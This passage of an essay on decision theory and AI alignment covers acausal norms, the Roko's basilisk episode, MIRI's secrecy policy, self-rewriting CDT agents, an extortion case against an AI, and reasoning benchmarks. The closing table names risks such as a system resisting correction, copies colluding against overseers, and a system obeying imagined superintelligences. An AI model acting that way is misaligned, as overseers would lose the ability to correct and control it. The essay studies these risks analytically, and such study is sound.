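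4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because the system has just proved line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

The assumption is that everyone will support the norm if they can prove that a proof of its support would lead to actual support. The lemma shows that this conditional willingness is enough for everyone to support the norm, so no agent has to commit first. Agents that reason this way avoid both the computation that detailed simulations require and the risk of creating conscious beings inside them.

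Critch also thinks a civilisation would do better to ask what a great many others would approve of than to concentrate on bargains with one distant agent at a time. He suspects that respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a home or a national border, would be widely accepted. On a cosmic scale, this norm would require a civilisation to get others' consent before filling their surroundings with copies of itself or its ideas. He expects norms like these to look fairly ordinary, because human moral philosophers have long been working towards them.

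Wei Dai asked why distant civilisations would settle on norms when they might instead combine their goals into a single utility function. He added that many of them could be misaligned AIs that other species built by accident, which would make their preferences even harder to guess. Critch replied that merging goals already requires rules about boundaries. The parties have to decide, for example, whether to add or multiply their utilities, and what to do about an agent that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share. This is a good reason to expect some rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would resemble human ones. Another commenter expected the most aggressive expansionists to control most of the resources and therefore have the most influence.

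A norm of consent would presumably forbid simulating an AI to mislead it. But the coercion doesn't require most civilisations to break the norm. If 1,000 civilisations could run the simulations and 999 declined, the remaining one could still run 999 copies of the AI by itself. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety.

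## Information hazards for people who study decision theory

Some alignment researchers would stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences, and a few people have advised humans not to think about them either. Parts of decision theory have had a reputation for being dangerous to read about since 2010, mostly because of a forum post known as Roko's basilisk. The post's argument does not work, but it has frightened some readers, and an attempt to suppress the post made it famous.

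### What counts as an information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information because many of its dangers are obvious. He sorts the hazards into types but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are.

The basilisk argument can be an information hazard even if it is wrong. The definition covers only true information, but it is true that somebody once made this frightening argument about AI, and a reader who learns this may lose sleep. One of Bostrom's examples works the same way. Bob obeys every command in a certain scripture, and one of them is to drink sea water. The command is a bad one, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning this harms Bob.

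People who call decision theory dangerous may have any of three harms in mind. The table lists each harm with the closest hazard types in Bostrom's catalogue.

| Alleged harm | Closest type of hazard | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress: the reader becomes anxious | Psychological reaction hazard | Reports from readers and forum moderators |
| Exposure: knowing about a threat makes the reader a target for it | Knowing-too-much hazard | Argument alone, and the argument fails |
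| Misuse: publication helps a bad actor or a badly designed AI | Idea, attention and enemy hazards | Argument, with examples from other fields |

Knowledge can expose people to harm in ordinary life. A blackmailer can't get anything from a target who doesn't know about the threat, and some schoolchildren get bullied for knowing too much. Knowledge can also weaken a negotiator, as Nora's camera did in the game of Chicken. In all these cases, the other party already exists and can find out what the target knows.

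Other fields also have clear examples of misuse. Anyone who learned that a fission bomb was possible had a head start on building one, even without the plans. Experts can help an adversary just by revealing which weaknesses worry them most.

### The post and the ban

In July 2010, a user called Roko published a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded. It drew on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner to FDT, which allows agents to cooperate across time if they can predict each other well enough. Roko suggested that a future AI built to do good might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all they could to reduce them. The prospect of punishment was supposed to make people help sooner. He thought the threat would apply especially to people who had thought of the argument.

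The argument has three basic faults. Once the AI existed, punishing anyone for the past could not make it exist any sooner. No human can model such an agent well enough to bargain with it. And nobody has a motive to threaten people who ignore threats.

Roko meant the post as a criticism of Yudkowsky's informal proposal that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want after further reflection, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, which reprints the main statements from both sides, reports that LessWrong users broadly rejected his argument. The name "basilisk" came from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. A 1988 science fiction story by David Langford had already used the word for an image that harms anyone who sees it.

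Yudkowsky replied angrily, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky said he wanted to spare people such nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone who thought about them in enough detail. But in the same comment he doubted that anyone who would think about them this way knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure that he knew it himself. He also gave the obvious answer, which was to accept mutually beneficial trades and ignore all acausal blackmail.

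In a 2014 Reddit comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had feared that some unknown variant might be. He saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the danger, because he thought reading it could not benefit anyone. He had also been shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would post it publicly. As far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had never harmed anyone in the way Roko described. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* reports that Roko came to regret the post.

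The two explanations are compatible, since the 2010 comment already expressed doubt that the threat could work. But outsiders had good reason to misread it. Yudkowsky wrote part of it in capital letters and said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil. He later admitted he should have made it clear that he didn't believe Roko's argument.

### Why the threat has no force

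A CDT agent would never carry out such a threat, because a punishment can't change what people did in the past. This argument is sound, but it doesn't cover FDT agents. An FDT agent may keep a costly promise after receiving the benefit, as the traveller does when she pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. Yudkowsky pointed out that theories which allow such cooperation might also allow an agent to carry out a threat.

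But the driver helps her only because he can tell that she will pay. Someone who worries about the basilisk is in the driver's position, and would have to predict what a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet would do.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a person does what the agent wants if the agent really would carry out its threat, and *q* the chance if it is only bluffing. Let *b* be what the agent gains when the person complies, and *c* the amount it expects to spend on carrying out the threat. A real threat is better for the agent than a bluff only if:

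(*p* − *q*) × *b* > *c*

A person who can't tell a real threat from a bluff will behave the same way in both cases. Then *p* equals *q*, the left side is zero, and carrying out the threat is a pure loss. This is true however large the stakes are, because the gain is multiplied by zero.

One reader asked why the agent wouldn't carry out the threat if doing so made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. It could have that effect only if people's behaviour depended on whether the agent would really carry it out. Vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't create this dependence, since the person would imagine the same thing either way. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this sort of blackmail, even if they tried.

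Even if someone had that knowledge, ignoring the threat would remove the reason to make it. If the person never complies, *p* and *q* are both zero. People don't have to announce this policy or prove anything, because they already follow it by going about their ordinary lives. Theorists haven't developed this point into a complete theory of blackmail. According to Alignment Forum, nobody has formally defined a situation in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer, but nobody has shown that FDT-like agents would give in to it either.

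Learning about these theories doesn't make people vulnerable. As one LessWrong commenter noted, understanding a decision theory, even deeply, is different from having a mind that implements it. Someone who has studied FDT still makes decisions with an ordinary human brain.

### When an explanation doesn't reassure

About once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something similar. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Arnold, one of the moderators, writes that other users used to explain why there was nothing to fear, and the new user would then ask about some special case they hadn't covered. Arnold came to think that many of these people were caught in a loop of anxiety, and that further argument kept it going.

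He does give arguments, including Yudkowsky's. He adds that making a specific deal with an AI by simulating it would take something like a planet-sized brain, and that a human vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count. But he also offers a reason to stop thinking about acausal threats that doesn't depend on settling the theory. If thinking about them were risky, more thinking wouldn't help, and if it isn't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time.

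In another LessWrong discussion, a reader objected to the claim that humans know too little about superintelligences to guess what they would want. The reader pointed out that anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a top chess program will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen, even though nobody can predict its exact moves. People might similarly know enough about a future AI to guess some of its aims.

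The objection is right that being ignorant of the details doesn't mean knowing nothing. Others in the discussion gave several answers:

- Chess has fixed rules and people have long experience of it, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how superintelligences would deal with others across time.
- Different possible AIs would want different things, so the argument doesn't recommend any particular action.
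- People partly decide for themselves whether such threats work, because threats that nobody acts on are pointless.
- Fear can make an abstract argument seem more plausible than it is, so it is reasonable to fall back on common sense when an argument is both frightening and hard to check.

The reader correctly replied that the chances of opposite demands need not cancel out exactly. But the chess comparison has another weakness. A chess program has no reason to pretend that it values its queen, whereas an agent that makes threats would rather bluff than use resources to carry them out. A person could therefore guess all of the agent's aims correctly and still not know whether it would carry out a threat, and have no way to bargain with it.

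None of this fully persuaded the reader, which fits Arnold's experience. Another reader commented on his essay that they had been thinking about the subject for about ten months. They had tried to confront their fears by reading more, but still felt stuck, and even an article meant to be reassuring had made the subject a bit scarier.

Arnold advises starting with sleep, food, exercise and company, even if the exercise is only a ten-minute walk. He suggests asking a friend for one or two conversations to understand the problem well enough to move on. Talking in person or by video is probably better than messaging. He also expects a therapist to help, and a commenter added that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, he recommends seeing a psychiatrist. He guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical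 help is relevant in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month.

He describes all this as a first guess and admits he hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But he knows around 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, aren't worried about extortion, and spend their time on work, music, hiking and friends.

One commenter agreed that extortion between future AIs and present-day humans probably doesn't work, but thought that dealings between advanced AI systems raised problems worth studying. Arnold replied that studying them was not a useful goal for someone currently distressed. He compared it to texting an ex at two in the morning after a recent break-up, which he said may sometimes be a good idea, but probably only once the person has stopped wanting to so badly.

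These accounts are good evidence that the subject upsets some people, but they don't show how many, because moderators hear only from those who write in. The argument may not have caused all of the distress, since Arnold thinks some people were already anxious and attached their anxiety to it.

### What the ban achieved

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

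A few months after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post about the basilisk, an anonymous editor added an account of the argument to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a website that criticises ideas its editors consider irrational. The editor assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because LessWrong users believed it. Other editors thought that Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he had been attacking them. LessWrong users couldn't easily correct either mistake on their own site while the ban lasted, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the basilisk for several years.

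In 2014, the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, it led Musk and Grimes to meet. Far more people have probably heard of it than would ever have read the original post.

In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one user said that trying to hush up the idea was a mistake and that Roko's post should have been "a teaching moment". Another complained that the official position was buried in comments behind long chains of references, so it looked less convincing than a well-presented article, even a misleading one.

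The secrecy also weakened the reassurance. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he knew of further obstacles to the basilisk but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around the ones he had given. The reader who made the chess comparison suspected that he might have mentioned them only to discourage people from thinking about the basilisk. Yudkowsky thought experts should never discuss such ideas, even to explain why they fail. This rule works badly when the main harm is fear, though it makes sense for weapon design, where explaining why one version fails might help somebody build a better one.

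Bostrom says that when partial information is the danger, the best response may be to provide more. A short, public explanation of the argument's faults would probably have served most readers better than the ban. Arnold's experience shows that it would not have helped everyone, but the people he describes needed a different kind of help rather than a deletion.

The basilisk's notoriety may also have made it harder for acausal reasoning to get careful outside criticism. Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid topics that attract cranks, because working on them looks bad. Acausal reasoning was already an unusual subject before it was linked to a famous horror story. However, the basilisk is a single, odd case, and the Alignment Forum cautions against drawing strong conclusions about information hazards from it.

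### MIRI's closed research

MIRI's later secrecy was meant to prevent misuse, not to protect readers. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that even before this policy MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory.

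Soares was worried that a better understanding of reasoning might help people build more powerful AI before they could make it safe. He used two examples from mathematics to explain why this was uncertain. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing an idea like this carries little risk. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them could do harm that nobody would notice for years.

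He called this outcome plausible but gave no case in which MIRI's published work had caused it. He also wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or FDT, and that these theories had no practical relevance to them. That is a reason to think the publications were harmless in the short run, though they could still have a slow effect.

Language models train on public text, so an essay about how agents might threaten each other could also teach a badly designed AI something harmful. But the model would probably train on the rebuttals too, and the puzzles and arguments have been public for so long that withholding another general paper would change very little.

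Soares had better evidence for another benefit of secrecy. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, because they didn't have to check each idea for dangers before sharing it with colleagues. These are their own impressions, but Bostrom cites a study with a similar finding. After the US Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. This is a good reason to keep early discussions private, but it doesn't justify withholding the results afterwards.

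Soares expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, slow down researchers elsewhere, and deprive MIRI of feedback from outsiders. Fundraising does not seem to have become harder. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and MIRI decided against a formal winter fundraiser partly because it had received so much support.

MIRI's main secret project was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's trained networks. In December 2020, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. Most of MIRI's other research was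 also still closed by default then.

Decision theory stayed in public view. The publications MIRI highlighted in 2020 included a revised argument that CDT agents can be led into a sure loss, which Demski considered a fairly large result. MIRI spent part of the next two years looking for better plans while supporting its theoretical work on a smaller scale. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research.

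When MIRI announced the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least provide data on the effects of such a step (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). It has provided very little. Most ambitious research fails anyway, so the project's failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy prevented any harm. Most potential critics never saw the underlying theory, so if it was wrong, the mistake may have taken longer to find.

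Bostrom also warns, drawing on an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on military secrecy, that people who control secrets gain status from them and so tend to overestimate the danger of publication. A research group can reduce this bias without publishing everything. Soares mentioned sharing particular findings with other closed safety groups. If a group did this early, and chose some readers who doubted both the theory and its dangers, it would still get much of the criticism that secrecy usually prevents.

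## Which questions can be left to AI systems

MIRI's main secret project largely failed, and the problems behind it are still open. People may not need to solve them if a capable, well-meaning AI could do so better. They could then focus on making the AI well-meaning and leave decision theory to it.

### The case for delegation

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog makes this case for philosophy in general. Philosophy needs few experiments, and working out the right choice in Newcomb's problem needs none, so progress would not have to wait for laboratories. People evolved some philosophical insight as a by-product of a general ability to reason, whereas developers could aim for it directly. Advanced AI would also provide a huge amount of intellectual labour for inventing better methods.

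Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer, thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build an AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The writer thinks even an AI that falls short will probably get closer to those answers than people do. Current models reason about philosophy worse than PhD students but better than most undergraduates.

If AI systems will understand decision theory better than the people who would otherwise decide these questions, that is a good reason to leave the questions to them, even if they make mistakes.

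In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein consider the argument that a capable agent might be expected to improve its own decision procedure. An agent that decides badly loses things it wants, so it seems to have a reason to improve, and choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision that a capable agent might get right. They reply that the agent would have to judge any replacement by the procedure it already has.

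### A rewrite at one o'clock

Suppose that at one o'clock a CDT agent becomes able to rewrite itself. At three it will face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The predictor scans the agent at either noon or two and settles the contents of the opaque box then. Even at noon the predictor can work out how the agent will rewrite itself, so both scans are equally accurate.

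At one o'clock the agent compares two rules it could follow at three. Let *q* be its probability that a predictor who scanned it at noon put the million in the box. It calculates:

| Rule for three o'clock | Value if the scan is at two | Value if the scan was at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

If the scan hasn't happened yet, becoming a one-boxer will cause the predictor to fill the box, so the agent becomes one. If the scan was at noon, the agent treats the contents as settled, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *q* is. It therefore adopts the rule of taking one box unless the prediction came before one o'clock. The noon predictor foresaw this exception and usually left the box empty. The agent averages $11,000 against that predictor, while an agent without the exception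 would have averaged $990,000.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* points out that any agents the rewritten agent builds will keep the same dividing line. Further rounds of self-improvement therefore don't remove the exception. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the rewritten agent would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a clone made after the rewrite and defect against a clone made before it.

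A CDT agent does not count the noon predictor's million as a result of the rewrite, so that money gives it no reason to leave out the exception. Some critics overlook this when they doubt that the agent would include the exception, on the grounds that a successor without it would win more money. A better objection is that exceptions take effort to write. If the agent sees only one chance in 10,000 of meeting a predictor who scanned it before one o'clock, the exception is worth 0.0001 × $1,000, or 10 cents. The agent might then leave it out to keep its code simple, but it would not have corrected its reasoning about such predictors.

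Defenders of CDT can deny that the exception is a flaw. Arbital quotes the philosopher James Joyce on Rachel, who takes the $1,000 and misses the million. Joyce argues that she can wish she were the type of person for whom the predictor leaves a million and still think she was right to take the $1,000. By contrast, Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one, as CDT does in Newcomb's problem.

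Arbital illustrates the inconsistency with an agent who, before the predictor arrives, pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. If she later got the chance, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away.

This dispute would make the rewrite harder to supervise. Most specialists favour taking both boxes, so a panel of decision theorists who reviewed the agent's new code might well approve the exception. An agent that corrects itself moves closer to its own standard without testing whether that standard is right.

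### An attacker with an old copy

An adversary could profit from the exception. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays her $100 million. She dislikes risk, so she will release it only if she is confident the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before she decides.

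A rule of never paying would protect the AI, because the researcher would foresee it and hold back the virus. But she bases her forecast on the original code, which the rewrite can't affect, so a CDT agent concludes that adopting the rule would do nothing to stop the virus. If the virus came, the rule would raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent could be willing to pay $49 million to prevent anyone from installing the rule.

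An FDT agent adopts the rule because it treats the researcher's forecast as depending on its own decision. EDT is unstable in much the same way as CDT, according to Soares and Fallenstein.

For a trained model, the equivalent of the original code would be an earlier version that a thief or a rival had kept. Predicting a heavily modified system from an old version would be hard, and developers don't let current models redesign themselves by calculating the causal effects of each change. The example disproves the claim that any capable agent will repair its own decision theory, but it is weak evidence about what trained models will do. Unlike the CDT agent, a trained model may also correct its decision theory after reading a good argument, provided it can tell which arguments are good.

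### Teaching a system to do philosophy

Wei Dai would start with the methods an AI uses to do philosophy. He compares solving decision theory to factoring a large number, where looking for a general method is easier than finding the factors by hand. The equivalent for decision theory is to study metaphilosophy, which covers what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it sound. If people understood philosophical reasoning well enough, they could program it into an AI. Otherwise, they could have the AI use human philosophers as a guide without knowing why the philosophers' reasoning works.

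Dai suspects that sound methods of philosophy are easier to converge on than a correct decision theory because they can be reached from a wider range of starting points. It seems clear to him that people's natural way of making decisions would not lead them to the correct decision theory, but he finds it plausible that their way of doing philosophy would lead them to sound methods. If he is right, an AI that began with slightly faulty methods of philosophy would gradually correct them, whereas the rewritten CDT agent keeps its exception forever.

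This is a guess about one species, humans, whose philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after more than 50 years. They may be converging slowly or not at all.

Another objection is that the plan is circular, because people may need the solution in order to build the safe AI that is supposed to find it. Dai doesn't claim to have resolved this. He would prefer that everyone wait to build such systems until researchers had studied every aspect of safety, but he doesn't think that is feasible. If people build a superintelligence, he expects them to need its help with philosophy, because philosophical progress would otherwise fall disastrously behind progress in other fields.

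The AI doesn't need the answer at the start, which makes the circularity less strict. One of Dai's critics wanted researchers to verify that an AI had no flaws, but allowed that a flawed one could be acceptable if it would fix itself within 100 years and nobody exploited it first. On that view, people need a system that reasons well enough to improve and avoids irreversible decisions until it has.

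Nobody knows how to check that a system reasons well enough. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai says he isn't making much progress on the subject by himself and asks why almost nobody else is interested. There may also be no single correct way to do philosophy. If so, an AI's answers would depend largely on the methods it started with, and people would have to choose those methods themselves.

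### What AlignedBot can't look up

Handing questions over to an AI can leave much undecided, as an imaginary dialogue between two copies of an AI called AlignedBot illustrates. AlignedBot shares its developers' values and is as capable as possible in every field where feedback can show who is right. It has already secured humanity's survival. One copy asks what they should do about acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other. The other suggests doing whatever serves their values, according to the most reasonable decision theory and probabilities.

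Neither copy can say what "most reasonable" means. One proposes asking some copies of themselves to reflect on it, but these two are the copies that people asked to do this. They then try to quantify one part of the problem, and the first copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that distant superintelligences who love creating pointy shapes make decisions as it does. It defends the principles behind this estimate by saying that they have produced accurate forecasts and good results elsewhere. The second replies that those principles determine what counts as a good result. They finally decide to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and idealise it, but one of them then asks what "idealise" means.

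The dialogue is a deliberate caricature, and a real system would presumably have more to say at each step. But greater intelligence doesn't obviously supply what the copies lack. There is no forecasting record for agents that nobody can observe, and the copies have no agreed standard for what makes a decision a catastrophic mistake. If training gave them a poor starting view on this, their successors could inherit it.

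Fixing the standard in advance is also risky. Suppose an AI commits to doing what a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" by the way it currently assigns probabilities. If it later decides that method is mistaken, the commitment will still bind it to that method.

### What the tests measure

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measured how well language models reason about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle in practice. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they collaborated with Anthropic. Their index combines three tests:

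| Test | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | How closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Whether a model's probabilities and preferences are logically consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Whether a model answers questions about predictors and copies correctly | about 100 |

The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models may do better.

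Models do best on DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice capability questions. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, with Opus 5 answering the questions Fable 5 refused. A second expert checked every answer, so this is good evidence that the best models can reason accurately about Newcomb-like problems.

A high score on DTBench is poor evidence that AI systems can settle the disputes about the decision problems it covers. A question can have an agreed answer if it asks what follows from stated assumptions. For example, anyone who knows the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem can calculate what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, but that calculation doesn't show whether an agent ought to follow EDT. DTBench's 130 questions about attitudes don't count towards the score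 because they have no objectively correct answers.

A causal decision theorist and an evidential one could both get all 407 capability questions right. Human specialists understand what each theory recommends but still disagree about which is correct. A model's opinion on which is correct may also depend more on its training than on any argument, since training Kimi K2.6 on games against itself moved its opinions towards causal decision theory.

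LMCA comes closer to testing the judgement that delegation needs. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, describe an earlier version of it. They reasoned that people who can't agree on a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular argument is any good. One item claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
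- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the same objection at 0.9.

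Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The highest achievable score is only about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her. In the earlier version, a model could also have gained points by recognising style, since long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and critiques by language models were disproportionately weak. Even a perfect judge of single arguments would still have to weigh the good ones against each other, which is where one-boxers and two-boxers disagree.

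ACCoRD can expose unreliable reasoning, such as a model judging two claims more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. But passing is less informative than failing, since a model can be consistently wrong. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reflection might only make mistaken starting points more coherent.

### Beyond the questions people can check

People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using this ability in stages. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions, until the systems surpassed them. Each generation of systems would then grade the next. The drawback is that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might deserve the same grade, as might a brilliant causal decision theorist and a brilliant evidential one.

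Carl Shulman has proposed training several superintelligences that reason by different rules, for example about how far to trust intuitions and how much to value simplicity. People would test them in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to whichever did best. This could eliminate bad habits of thought, but it is less useful for choosing a decision theory. CDT, EDT and FDT agree about most everyday decisions, so three agents, each following one of these theories, could have identical test records. Real Newcomb experiments would distinguish the agents, but two-boxers would still call the test unfair.

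Bentham's Bulldog would trust AI systems most when very different methods lead them to the same answer. That is sensible if the systems are independent, but models trained on much the same text may share its mistakes.

### Sorting the questions

AI systems can already take on the parts of decision theory that people can check, such as proofs and calculations of what a theory recommends in a new case. Whether people can leave the rest to them depends largely on whether a system will have to act before anyone has a good answer. The choice between CDT and FDT can wait for years if the system can't make binding commitments or rewrite itself in the meantime. But a system may have to reply to a threat within a day, so developers need to give it at least a provisional rule beforehand.

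In the table, a question can wait if people could safely deploy a powerful system before answering it. The entries are judgements based on the assumption that people can still correct the system when they deploy it.

| Question | What fails if the answer is wrong | Can it wait? | Could people undo the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision theory is correct? | The system chooses badly when others can predict it | Yes, if it can't yet rewrite itself or take irreversible steps | Yes, until it acts on the error or builds it into a successor |
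| How should an agent reason about acts it won't take? | It rejects a good option because of a false belief about the result | Mostly, if people can spot and override strange choices | Usually, by retraining |
| When should it trust a successor or a change to itself? | It passes on altered goals, or resists correction | No, if it can change itself or build other systems | Only while people can restore an earlier version |
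| How should it respond to threats? | It rewards extortion, or refuses and suffers the harm | No, once outsiders can make demands of it | Small losses, yes; catastrophic ones, no |
| Which commitments should it make, and when? | It binds itself to demands that clash with someone else's | The commitments can wait, but limits on making them can't | Not if the commitment is truly binding |
| What counts as a fair bargain? | It loses good deals or accepts bad ones | Only until the first serious negotiation | Yes in small, repeated deals; perhaps not in a serious one |
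| When should copies cooperate? | They waste resources in conflict, or collude against their overseers | No, once copies bargain with or monitor each other | Usually, unless collusion has cost people control |
| How should it reason about distant superintelligences? | It serves or obeys agents that it has only imagined | The theory can wait, but safeguards can't | Not if it has already given away control |
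| What makes philosophical reasoning sound? | Every answer that people delegate may inherit the mistake | A full account can wait, but a reasonable starting point can't | Perhaps, if the system stays open to criticism and somebody notices |
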